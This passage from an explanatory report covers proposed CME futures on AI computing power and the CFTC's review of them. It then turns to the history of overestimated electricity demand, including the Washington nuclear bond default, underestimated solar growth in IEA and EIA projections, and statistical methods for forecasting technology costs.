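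Other companies have rival plans. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has made a deal with the price-data start-up Ornn, according to Semafor. Another exchange, Architect, is working on contracts with a different benchmark (Chmiel 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). When the review of its own contracts dragged on, CME complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

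CME missed its October date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, extended its review in September and again in November, this time by at least 60 days. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* that trading may therefore not start before early 2027. CME agreed to the second delay on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime.

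In August, the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) raised the concern that the regulator might not be able to observe or verify the data used to calculate a compute price, and asked whether it should allow trading on such a price. Companies negotiate most GPU rents in private, and those deals account for most of the money spent. An index has to rely on the remaining data, which includes list prices that the cloud companies set themselves.

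Suppose a trader has bought 10,000 of the CME contracts, so that a ten-cent rise in the index is worth $730,000. Renting 1,000 GPUs for a day at 50 cents per GPU-hour above the going rate costs only $12,000 extra. If the index relied on a marketplace so small that these rentals raised it by ten cents, the trader would gain about 60 times the extra cost.

The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). Andrawes Bahou, the head of the start-up Compute Desk, warned that an index based on short-term rents would very probably be manipulated, because few deals take place and moving the price costs little (letter quoted in 金融界). Bahou has a commercial interest in the matter, since Compute Desk supplies the index for a competing contract that Nodal Exchange announced in September (*From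 Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, 2026). But Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, raised a similar concern that related companies in a thin market can trade with each other to create an impression of demand.

Some analysts already use a substitute for futures prices. In April 2026, Silicon Data began publishing a "GPU Forward Curve" of expected rental prices, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as the first standardised look at future GPU costs. Until a large market trades on such a curve, it is closer to a data company's forecast than to a futures price.

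### An hour that cannot be stored

GPU time can't be stored, so computing power lacks the link between spot and futures prices that holds for oil. If H100s rent for $2.40 an hour today and the futures price for next summer is $4, nobody can buy GPU-hours now, store them and sell them next summer. Interest, storage costs and convenience yield therefore don't enter the futures price, which depends only on the expected spot price and the risk premium.

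The lack of storage also makes spot prices for computing power more volatile. When oil runs short, traders can draw on stocks, which softens the price rise. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a proposal for a market in AI inference (the running of trained models), notes that inference has no such reserve, "so the price is the buffer". A developer can postpone a training run for a month if rents are too high, but a customer who needs answers for users that afternoon can't wait.

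The CFTC cites electricity as a precedent. It is also hard to store in bulk, but electricity futures have traded for decades, so the storage problem doesn't rule out a market in computing power. The difficulty of storage may even make the futures curve easier to interpret in one way. An oil curve may slope downwards because refiners want to keep their tanks full, whereas a downward slope in a GPU curve must mean that traders either expect lower rents or demand payment for taking on risk.

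The risk premium could be large, though. Cloud companies and their lenders have a lot of money in chips and would lose heavily if rents fell, so many will want to sell futures. If they expected a rent of $2.00 in a year but accepted $1.80 for certainty, anyone who read the futures curve as a forecast would underestimate the expected rent by 10%. Traders who can store oil limit how far its futures price can rise above the spot price, but GPU-hours can't be stored, so only speculators' willingness to buy the futures limits the premium.

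Computing power is also harder to define in a contract than oil, because the hardware keeps changing. A barrel of a given grade of crude is the same product in 2026 as in 1996. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) points out that a new generation of AI chips arrives every 18 to 24 months, so the chip behind a twelve-month contract may be obsolete by expiry. CME's contracts run for up to 36 months.

Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an H100 and rents for $4.50 an hour. A customer who can use either will pay at most $1.50 an hour for the H100. If the H100 rented for $2.40 before, its rent has fallen by 38%, even if demand for computing is growing quickly. An exchange can avoid this problem by defining the contract as a quantity of work rather than an hour on a particular chip. The "standardised compute unit" that CME and Silicon Data presented in May 2026 equals one H100 running for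 an hour at a set numerical precision, and fixed coefficients convert other chips into it. But how much faster a new chip is depends on the job, so a fixed coefficient will be wrong for many customers. The contracts that CME eventually proposed are for named chips, which makes them easy to define but ties them to chips that lose value as better ones arrive.

*AI Token Futures Market* puts Nvidia's share of the market for high-end AI chips at over 80% and compares its influence to OPEC's over oil. This adds a difficulty for traders in GPU futures, who would partly be guessing at one company's pricing and production plans, much as oil forecasters in 1985 had to guess what Saudi Arabia would do.

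### From rents to electricity demand

*Measuring AI Usage Supply-Demand*, a post for a forum of investment professionals, presents the forward curve for GPU rents as a way to judge whether the supply of AI computing will outgrow demand. The CFTC similarly suggests that futures could show what traders expect of AI adoption. The idea has some merit, but the curve gives prices rather than the quantities electricity planners need.

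H100 rents rose from $1.70 to $2.35 in five months. If the number of chips for rent was fixed over that period, demand must have grown, and the higher rent then removed the excess. How much demand grew depends on how sensitive customers are to price. With an elasticity of demand of 0.1, growth of about 3% would explain the whole rise in rents. With an elasticity of 1, it would take 38%. Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to choose between these estimates. Rents can also stay flat while electricity use doubles, if chip supply and demand double together. A forecaster therefore has to combine rents with data on chip sales. If shipments are growing fast and rents do not fall, demand must be growing fast as well.

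An index of short-term chip rents covers only part of the market. The largest AI companies run most of their work on chips that they own or have reserved on multi-year contracts, and the index does not include that use. A few big reservations could leave the rental market short of chips and drive up the index. If those companies later released spare capacity, the index would fall, even if the total number of chips in use kept rising.

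Rents are a better guide to how much AI companies will pay for electricity. *Bits-to-Watts* uses cloud prices to infer the value of the electricity used by more than 75 types of rented machine. As a rough example, an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour. At a rent of $2.40 an hour, that is $1.60 of revenue per kilowatt-hour, or $1,600 per megawatt-hour, while wholesale electricity usually costs tens of dollars per megawatt-hour. If the electricity price doubled from $50 to $100 per megawatt-hour, running the chip would cost less than eight cents more an hour. The $1,600 overstates what a company would pay in the long run, because the rent also has to cover the chip and the building. But once the chips are installed, higher electricity prices would give companies little reason to switch them off.

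It also explains why developers are in a hurry to connect to the grid. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values each hour that a chip waits for electricity at the H100's spot rent of $2.40. By that measure, a site with 100,000 GPUs loses $2.1 billion if its grid connection comes a year late. The calculation assumes that the rent stays at $2.40 however much capacity is added, which is reasonable for one site but not for a whole country, because rents would fall if every delayed data centre opened at once.

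The most serious limitation for power companies is that CME's proposed contracts are too short. A developer who wants electricity from new power stations has to plan three to five years ahead, but the longest contract would expire after three years. A utility that ordered a plant today would find almost no futures prices for the years when the plant would run.

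## Utility forecasts that overestimated electricity demand

Utilities have few futures prices to guide them, so they rely on their own load forecasts. For two decades up to the early 1970s, US electricity use grew by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years, so a utility that assumed another doubling was usually right. In the decade after 1973, national use grew by only 2 to 3% a year. A utility that built for ten years of 7% growth and got 2.5% ended up with over 50% more capacity than it needed.

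### The fan of forecasts

Each year the industry's reliability council, NERC, added up the forecasts of utilities and regions to get a national forecast. Nelson and Peck (1985), in *The NERC Fan*, found that the forecasts from the 1970s systematically overestimated demand. The title refers to a graph that draws each ten-year forecast as a line starting from the latest actual figure. The lines spread out like the ribs of a fan, each less steep than the last. Utilities lowered their growth rates year after year, but the forecasts were still too high.

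Forecasts of electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest show the pattern. After bonds for two of the region's nuclear plants defaulted, the US Securities and Exchange Commission published its *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988), which compares eight successive forecasts for 1981–82 with actual use, in average megawatts (a year's energy divided by the hours in the year).

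| Forecast made in | Forecast for 1981–82 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 19,199 | +27% |
| 1975 | 18,492 | +22% |
| 1976 | 18,234 | +21% |
| 1977 | 17,789 | +18% |
| 1978 | 17,555 | +16% |
| 1979 | 17,298 | +15% |
| 1980 | 16,993 | +12% |
| 1981 | 16,105 | +7% |
| Actual use | 15,105 | |

The 1974 forecast implied growth of 5.3% a year between 1978–79 and 1981–82. Actual growth was 0.9%.

All seven revisions were downward. If forecasters use everything they know, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, and seven downward revisions in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. By the late 1970s, a reader could have improved on the official forecast by assuming the utilities would cut it again.

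### Five nuclear plants in Washington

In 1968, the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from dams in the Pacific Northwest, announced a plan with its customers to build 20 nuclear plants, two coal plants and more dams by 1990. According to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, Bonneville's administrators repeatedly warned of blackouts and rationing if the new plants were not built.

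The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency set up by public utilities, took on five of the nuclear plants. Bonneville backed the debt for plants 1 and 2 and most of plant 3. It could not do the same for plants 4 and 5, partly because of a change in tax rules, so 88 utilities signed "take-or-pay" contracts, promising to pay for the two plants even if the Supply System never finished them. In June 1976, a month before they signed, Bonneville formally notified its customers that it might not be able to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s.

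Seattle decided not to join. An environmental group had sued the city, which agreed to commission an independent study of its future demand. *Energy 1990* predicted that people would use less electricity as its price rose and that conservation could replace some new power stations. The city council voted against the plants in the same month that the 88 utilities signed.

The Supply System sold $2.25 billion of bonds for plants 4 and 5 from February 1977 to March 1981. This matched the original estimate of the plants' total cost, but by then plant 4 was only 16% complete and plant 5 only 11%. In May 1981 a new budget put the cost at almost $12 billion. The Supply System stopped work and cancelled both plants in January 1982.

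In June 1983, the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities lacked the authority to sign the contracts. The Supply System defaulted that summer, then the largest municipal bond default in American history. Justice Brachtenbach of the same court put the cost of repaying the bonds with interest at about $7.2 billion. Of the other three plants, the Supply System finished only plant 2, stopping work on plant 1 at 65% complete and on plant 3 at 76%.

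### Demand, costs and contracts

The Supply System expected plants 4 and 5 to produce about 1,700 average megawatts. The regional forecast from 1974, the year the Supply System agreed to build them, overestimated 1981–82 demand by 4,094 average megawatts, roughly what all five plants would have produced at the same rate. Financial History (2022) suggests that more rigorous forecasts might have shown plants 4 and 5 to be unnecessary, and Seattle's decision supports that view.

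The Northwest would probably have needed the power eventually. According to *Default for Washington Power?* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1983), the region's utilities had expected electricity demand to grow 7% a year from 1970 to 1980, but it grew about 4% a year. By 1983, forecasters expected growth of 2% a year up to 2000. At 2% a year from 1980, demand would have taken until about 1994 to reach the level utilities had forecast for 1980.

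Even a perfect demand forecast would not have kept costs down. Engineers were still designing the plants while crews built them, so changes often meant redoing finished work. The Supply System also kept its budgets "tight but attainable" because it feared that a larger budget would become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its first risk analyses, in 1977 and 1978, showed little chance of meeting those budgets, and the budget adopted in mid-1980 had a 20% chance of being met.

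The financing made the overruns worse. The 88 utilities did not have to pay until the plants were running or 1988, whichever came first, so the Supply System borrowed to cover interest as well as construction. By the last bond sale, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed went to interest. Between the first bond sale and the halt in construction, the amount it still had to raise grew from $3.2 billion to $8.9 billion.

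The SEC attributes the default itself to the court rulings. The first three plants had the same builder and relied on the same regional forecasts, and their costs also rose several times over, but their bondholders were paid because Bonneville's contracts held. Bonneville's customers bore the loss, and in 2020 they were still paying $87 million a year for the two of those plants that were never finished. Although the forecast and the overruns explain why so much money was wasted, the contracts determined who lost it.

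These causes also affected one another. Bonneville passed on the cost of the first three plants, and its average wholesale price rose fourfold between 1979 and 1983. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco attributes the slowdown in demand to higher prices. Higher prices can only be part of the explanation, because the 1974 forecast was already 12% too high in 1978–79, before Bonneville's steepest increases. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the national forecasts from 1974 to 1983, also points to unexpectedly slow economic growth.

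### Why the forecasts stayed too high

Many utilities assumed that demand would keep growing at the rate of the previous two or three years. For many of the smaller ones, the only written guidance was a 1965 Bonneville manual. In *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers*, Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) use the term "assumption drag" for this habit of keeping an assumption after evidence contradicts it.

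The way the utilities compiled the regional forecast also hid the problem. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities, and a committee added them to those of the large ones, checked the arithmetic and published the total. Bonneville then cited that total as evidence of a coming shortage. When a company was considering factory sites in several districts, each district's utility could include the same factory in its forecast. Agreement among more than a hundred utilities was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, like the agreement among the ten oil models of 1980.

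Bonneville's staff noticed the bias. In late 1979, they compared a decade of forecasts with actual loads and proposed ways to adjust, but managers did not make the adjustment until 1981. They then cut Bonneville's part of the forecast by 6.88%, which accounted for about half of that year's reduction in the regional total. The result was still 7% too high for 1981–82. Correcting for past bias made most of EIA's projections less accurate, but it would have helped Bonneville because its forecasts kept erring in the same direction.

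Some utilities also left customers' response to prices out of their forecasts, believing that power was so cheap that nobody would use less of it if rates rose. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices had been falling until the early 1970s, so utilities had little experience of how customers would react to an increase. Falling prices had also been one of the reasons demand grew. Suppose demand would grow by 6% a year at constant prices, and its price elasticity is 0.5. If prices fall by 2% a year, demand grows by 7%. If prices rise by 4% a year, it grows by only 4%. Anyone who extrapolated the 7% was assuming, perhaps without realising it, that prices would keep falling.

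Long building times made these errors expensive. When the 88 utilities signed up in 1976, the Supply System planned to finish plant 4 in 1982 and plant 5 in 1984. The table above shows an error of 7% for a forecast made in the same year as the demand it predicted, but over 20% for forecasts made five or more years ahead, so the utilities were committing money based on the least reliable part of the forecast. By the time they had better forecasts, cancelling the plants meant paying for the bonds and getting no power.

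Power plants and transmission lines still take years to build. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* gives building times of about four years for a large gas plant, more than ten for an average overhead transmission line and nearly twenty for the most recent American nuclear expansion. Developers can build or redesign data centres much faster, so they can change their plans after a utility has committed to a project.

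Economists have suggested that private utilities also have a financial reason to overbuild. Regulators let such a utility charge enough to cover its operating costs and earn a set return on its investment. In 1962, Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson analysed what happens when that return is higher than investors require:

extra profit = (allowed return − cost of capital) × capital invested

If the allowed return is 10% and the cost of capital is 8%, a $1 billion plant earns shareholders $20 million a year more than they require. This gives the utility a reason to use more capital than the cheapest way of producing power requires. The argument is about the mix of capital and other inputs, not about forecasting, but a high load forecast would help a utility persuade a regulator to approve a new plant.

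Critics doubt that regulation works this way in practice. Paul Joskow argued in 1974 that regulators do not continuously adjust prices to keep a utility's return fixed. Between reviews, a utility keeps what it saves by cutting costs, which discourages waste. The incentive to overbuild reverses if the allowed return falls below the cost of capital, as it did for many utilities during the inflation of the 1970s. It disappears if regulators refuse to let utilities charge customers for unneeded plants. A 1974 statistical test by Léon Courville found the effect in data on American power stations, but a 1976 test by William Boyes found no sign of it.

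The Washington plants are further evidence that the profit motive does not fully explain the overestimates. The Supply System belonged to public utilities, which had no shareholders, but their forecasts were still too high. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, some of these utilities wanted large plants of their own and feared losing customers to private utilities.

### Western utilities after 2000

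The oil shocks made the 1970s unusual, so a more recent record is a better test of whether the bias lasted. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen et al., 2016) compares load forecasts by 12 large utilities in the western United States with outcomes up to 2014. The forecasts come from one integrated resource plan per utility, dated between 2003 and 2007. These are public plans for meeting demand at the lowest cost and risk. The sample covers about a third of the region's customers and excludes California's three big private utilities, which plan under different rules.

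Eleven of the 12 utilities overestimated electricity use. Over the whole period, the errors ranged from 19% too high at Portland General Electric to 2% too low at NorthWestern Energy. Together, the utilities forecast 7.5% more electricity than their customers used. On average, they expected electricity use to grow 1.6% a year, but it hardly grew.

The utilities overestimated demand mainly because they overestimated economic growth, according to the journal version of the study, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018). All the forecasts predate the recession that began in 2008, so the 12 errors largely reflect one event and are weak evidence of a lasting bias.

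Later revisions are stronger evidence, because the utilities already knew about the recession. The table shows growth per year from the start of each forecast to 2014.

| Utility | Period | Forecast growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avista | 2006–2014 | 2.35% | −0.07% |
| Avista | 2009–2014 | 1.78% | −0.41% |
| Avista | 2011–2014 | 1.62% | −1.11% |
| Portland General Electric | 2007–2014 | 1.78% | 0.23% |
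| Portland General Electric | 2009–2014 | 2.10% | 0.09% |
| Portland General Electric | 2012–2014 | 2.30% | −0.18% |

Avista lowered its forecasts, but actual growth fell too, so the gap hardly narrowed. Portland General Electric raised its forecasts. Most of the utilities expected the economy to recover as quickly as it had after earlier recessions, and about three quarters of them relied on outside economic forecasts. The shorter periods are sensitive to the weather in their first and last years, but nearly all the revised forecasts that Carvallo and colleagues examined were too high. (The study is inconsistent about PacifiCorp, whose first forecast is too high in one comparison and too low in another.)

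More complex models were only slightly more accurate. By the study's ratings of complexity, the average absolute error was about 4% for the three utilities with the most complex models, 10% for the five in the middle and 7% for the three with the simplest. With so few utilities, those differences could easily be due to chance. Customer mix also seems to have mattered, since utilities that sold more of their power to industry tended to have larger errors. Some utilities reported that industrial customers tell them about plans to move in or expand but rarely about plans to close.

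The utilities' alternative cases also understated the uncertainty. Nine of the utilities published low and high cases for energy use. Actual growth fell within the range for only two of them and was below the low case for the other seven.

The utilities still added about as much capacity as they had planned, including about 2.5 GW to replace old plants that closed. Carvallo and colleagues found no direct relationship between capacity additions and load growth, and suggest that other factors may have driven the utilities' decisions. This is consistent with the Averch-Johnson argument, but also with utilities building to meet environmental rules. More accurate forecasts therefore might not have changed what the utilities built.

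### The cost of building too little

Utilities have also underestimated demand, as EIA did for much of the 1990s, although a 1999 scare about computers' electricity use exaggerated demand. Among the 12 western utilities, Los Angeles expected its peak load to grow by 0.3% a year, but it grew by 1.8%. Sierra Pacific, in Nevada, expected its peak load to grow by 1.7% a year, but it grew by 3.4%, while annual energy use, which was forecast to rise, fell. A planner who looked only at annual energy would have concluded that Sierra Pacific needed no more capacity.

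Shortages can be sudden and dangerous. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's demand above the level planners had prepared for. This and other problems led grid operators to order power cuts on two days, and nearly half a million people lost power. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the case as an example of forecasting too little demand, though the failure had more to do with extreme weather than with a wrong estimate of long-term growth.

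Planners argue that it is better to build too much than too little, because a blackout costs more than a spare power station. Suppose a megawatt of peaking gas turbines costs $100,000 a year. If it is missing when needed, customers go without it for 50 hours, at a cost of $10,000 per megawatt-hour, or $500,000 in total. Building another megawatt is then worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 20%. The utility should therefore build enough to have an 80% chance of meeting demand, which means it will usually have capacity to spare.

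The conclusion depends on what the capacity costs. At $300,000 a year, an extra megawatt is worth building only if the chance of needing it is above 60%, so the utility should plan for slightly less than the median forecast. The estimated cost of plants 4 and 5 rose about fivefold, so even planners who were right to want a safety margin in 1976 had much less reason by 1981 to get it from those plants.

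The argument also supports having spare capacity rather than a high forecast. If forecasters add an undisclosed safety margin to the expected load and planners then add their usual reserve, customers pay for both margins.

Surplus capacity raises prices because utilities must spread the same fixed costs over fewer sales. A utility with fixed costs of $600 million that expects to sell 10 TWh needs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If its forecast is 27% too high, as the Northwest's was, it needs 7.6 cents, and the higher price may reduce sales further. Bessasparis and colleagues list emergency power purchases, postponed maintenance and lost industrial development among the costs of building too little. They do not estimate whether building too much or too little costs more overall.

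Some western utilities tried to limit both risks. Portland General Electric planned to sell surplus power to its neighbours and buy from them when it ran short. That works well if only one utility has misjudged its load, but a recession leaves the neighbours with a surplus too. Idaho Power and Avista preferred small plants that they could build quickly or postpone, so they could wait longer before committing. But a utility that does this may have to pass up large plants that would produce cheaper power.

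## Agency projections of solar and wind power

Energy agencies have made the opposite mistake with solar power, underestimating its growth for years. The best-known projections come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, which publishes long-range scenarios every year in its World Energy Outlook. The scenarios include annual additions, the capacity of the panels installed in a year, measured in gigawatts of output in full sunlight.

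In 2018, the world was adding about 100 GW of solar capacity a year. In the central scenario of the IEA's outlook that year, annual additions fell to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Additions instead grew by about 30% a year and reached 634 GW in 2025, according to Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026).

Other editions had the same flaw. The researcher Auke Hoekstra plots each edition's projected additions and the actual figures on one graph. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest data, then drew another nearly flat line. The EIA did much the same with oil prices in 1986.

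PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* shows that forecasts by the commercial research firms BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie were also too low. The table includes their 2019 forecasts and a recent one from the IEA's separate Renewables report, which pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) describes.

| Published | Forecaster | Annual solar additions | Later figure |
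|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IEA, World Energy Outlook | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 634 GW in 2025 |
| 2019 | BloombergNEF | 124–157 GW in 2021 | 160–209 GW (its own revised forecast for 2021) |
| 2019 | Wood Mackenzie | No more than 120–125 GW a year through 2024 | About 135 GW a year by 2021 |
| October 2025 | IEA, Renewables 2025 | Nearly 600 GW in 2025 | 634 GW |

The IEA published the forecast in the last row when three quarters of the year had passed, so the large apparent improvement is weak evidence of better forecasting. Its longer projections still show nearly constant annual solar additions, though at a much higher level than before. Renewables 2025 projected about 3,600 GW of additions from 2025 to 2030, or 600 GW a year. The next edition projects the same total for 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The World Energy Outlook for 2025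 projects average additions of 540 GW a year to 2035 in one scenario and 650 GW in the other (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*).

EIA has a similar record for the United States. Its 2022 scorecard gives an average error of 46.2% for solar generation and 29.4% for wind, for editions from 2007 on. Only 19.9% of the solar projections and 16.2% of the wind projections were too high. Poor data on small solar systems before 2014 account for some of the solar error. But percentages make underestimates look smaller than ratios would. If a projection is 46.2% too low, the actual figure is 1.86 times the projected one.

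### Why the projections were too low

EIA's assumption that tax credits will expire on schedule can make projected construction drop abruptly. Suppose a wind farm needs $50 per megawatt-hour to break even, power sells for $40 and the tax credit is worth $20. The farm is profitable only with the credit, so a model with these numbers will show construction stopping in the year the credit expires. If Congress renews the credit every few years, each new edition will show the same drop a few years later than the last. EIA says state laws requiring utilities to buy renewable power also raised construction above its projections.

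Costs fell faster than the agencies assumed. Cost data usually describe finished projects, so they are out of date. This matters little for gas plants, but when a product's price falls by 10% a year, three-year-old data overstate its current cost by 37%, even before the forecaster makes any assumptions about the future. Specialists have revised their forecasts by similar amounts. In 2020, wind experts expected costs in 2050 to be 50% lower than experts had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. New wind and solar plants also produced more electricity per gigawatt of capacity than older ones, which EIA lists as another reason for its projection errors.

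Many energy models also limit the share of electricity that can come from wind and solar, because their output depends on the weather. Koomey recalls that he and his colleagues found three layers of such limits in the 1999 version of EIA's model, and that these limits held back wind power even in scenarios with high carbon taxes. He suspects that the IEA's model had similar limits, though he had no direct evidence. If it did, the limits took effect oddly early. The IEA's projected growth stopped almost as soon as each projection began, but a limit meant to protect the grid should matter only once solar power's share is large.

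Koomey's main objection is that the IEA's flat lines ignored the effect of installations on costs. For more than four decades, the price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time the total capacity ever installed doubled (Our World in Data). Suppose that total is 500 GW and developers add 100 GW a year for 20 years. The total grows to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings, and the price falls by about 40%. Cheaper panels ought to sell better, but in the scenario annual sales stay the same. Forecasters who enter costs into a model as a fixed path leave out this feedback between installations and costs.

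### How much the assumptions explain

The agencies usually reply that these were projections, not forecasts, so a scenario was not wrong if governments later supported solar power more than it assumed.

The reply explains only part of the IEA's miss. The agency's central scenario, then called New Policies, already assumed that governments would renew their policies when they expired. The IEA also published a Current Policies scenario, in which policies lapse, and a Sustainable Development scenario with much stronger ones. Koomey compared the three in the 2018 edition and found that renewing policies raised annual installations in 2040 by about 50%, and that the stronger policies roughly doubled them again. Doubling the central scenario gives about 200 GW a year in 2040, but actual additions were already three times that in 2025. By the IEA's own estimates, much stronger policies would account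 for a factor of two, but the miss was a factor of more than six. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) likewise reports that even the most progressive scenarios since 1993 were far too low.

Policy probably did more in the real world than in the IEA's model, because support for solar power, above all in China, enlarged the industry and so made panels cheaper for everyone. A defender of the IEA could point to this, but it means that the IEA underestimated the effect of policy, which is a different problem from governments departing from the scenario's assumptions.

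Forecasts made without such conditions also help to test the reply. The IEA's five-year market forecasts had also been well below actual installations, according to PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019). BloombergNEF, which sells its forecasts to investors and has no reason to hold laws fixed, does better, with first-quarter forecasts that have averaged about 10% below actual deployment since 2011 (pv magazine). But those forecasts are made less than a year ahead, and 10% is a sizeable part of one year's growth.

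The unchanged-law assumption probably matters more for EIA, whose reference case does let the credits lapse. But the same assumption applied to both wind and solar power, and the solar errors were much larger. Falling costs are a likely reason, along with the data problem.

### Forecasting costs from past trends

Instead of modelling the whole energy system, a forecaster can extrapolate a technology's own cost record. There are two common rules. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, relates cost to experience:

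cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w)

For solar panels, w is about 0.32, which gives the 20% fall per doubling. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

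The two rules are hard to tell apart when production grows steadily. If cumulative production rises by 36% a year, a 20% fall in cost per doubling works out to a fall of nearly 10% a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond and colleagues, 2017) found that the two rules' forecast errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

If production stalled, costs would keep falling under Moore's law but nearly stop falling under Wright's law. Historical data can't easily show which law is right, because lower prices may also increase production by leading people to buy more panels.

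Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust a simple extrapolation. In their model, the logarithm of cost is a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + average trend + random shock

A shock is permanent. If a shortage of raw material raises the price of panels, the model expects later falls to start from the higher price, without a rebound to the old trend line. The forecast carries the average past change forward from the latest cost. Its error variance, in logarithms, is roughly:

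variance = s² × (t + t²/m)

Here s is the typical size of the yearly shocks, t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which pile up as time passes. The second comes from misjudging the trend, an error that repeats every year. (With few data, s is uncertain as well. Farmer and Lafond therefore multiply the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it when m is 5 but hardly matters when m is 33.)

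Their main example is solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over 33 years the log cost had fallen by 0.10 a year on average, with s at 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the calculation goes as follows:

- The median forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15 per watt.
- The variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, so the standard deviation is 0.76.
- An 80% interval is 1.28 standard deviations either way, a factor of 2.65, which gives $0.06 to $0.40.
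- The chance that panels cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 1%.

The simple formula's forecast is overconfident. Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to cluster, so the shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. After allowing for this, Farmer and Lafond put the chance of a higher price in 2030 at about 5%. The standard deviation rises to 1.03, and the 80% interval widens to between $0.04 and $0.56.

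Under this formula, forecasts from short records are especially uncertain. When the horizon is as long as the record, uncertainty about the trend adds as much variance as all the future shocks combined. This applies to a five-year forecast based on five years of AI data. With five years of data on solar panels instead of 33, the term in brackets for 2030 would have been 75 instead of 26. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Transistor costs, for example, fell by about 39% a year, with s at 0.24.

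The test involves some hindsight, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline over the whole record. One of these was nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. Experts also did badly on nuclear power, underestimating its American costs by a factor of about three for several decades. They were too pessimistic about solar, so a general belief that experts underestimate technology would have helped with solar but not with nuclear power.

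Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared four statistical models based on Wright's or Moore's law with surveys in which experts gave probabilities for future costs. They checked past forecasts for six energy technologies, looking at most ten years ahead, against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies.

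However, both groups were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual 2019 costs for five of the six technologies (CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*). Meng and colleagues attribute this to policies and market changes that affected the whole energy sector. Because of these shared causes, the six results are not independent, just as the errors of the 12 western utilities were not independent because they all missed the same recession. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that models always beat experts, and for a new technology with no cost record, experts may be the only source. In Farmer and Lafond's broader sample, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than predicted, so there is no good reason to add a standard correction for pessimism.

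In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used these methods to estimate what the world's energy system would cost. They forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water and electricity) and compared three scenarios. They found that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage.

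The result assumes that Wright's law is causal, so that building more panels makes them cheaper and a fast transition brings low costs sooner. If costs instead fall over time regardless of production, a country could wait and buy cheap panels later, and the case for moving quickly would rest more on fuel savings and climate benefits.

### From costs to quantities

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* forecasts costs "conditional on deployment", meaning that the researchers choose how much the world builds and the method gives the cost. Grid planners need to know the quantity, which even a good cost forecast does not determine. Suppose the log cost of panels falls by 0.10 a year for seven years. Sales double if the price elasticity of demand is 1 and grow eightfold if it is 3. Actual additions grew a little more than sixfold from 2018 to 2025, but nobody could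 have derived that from the cost trend alone.

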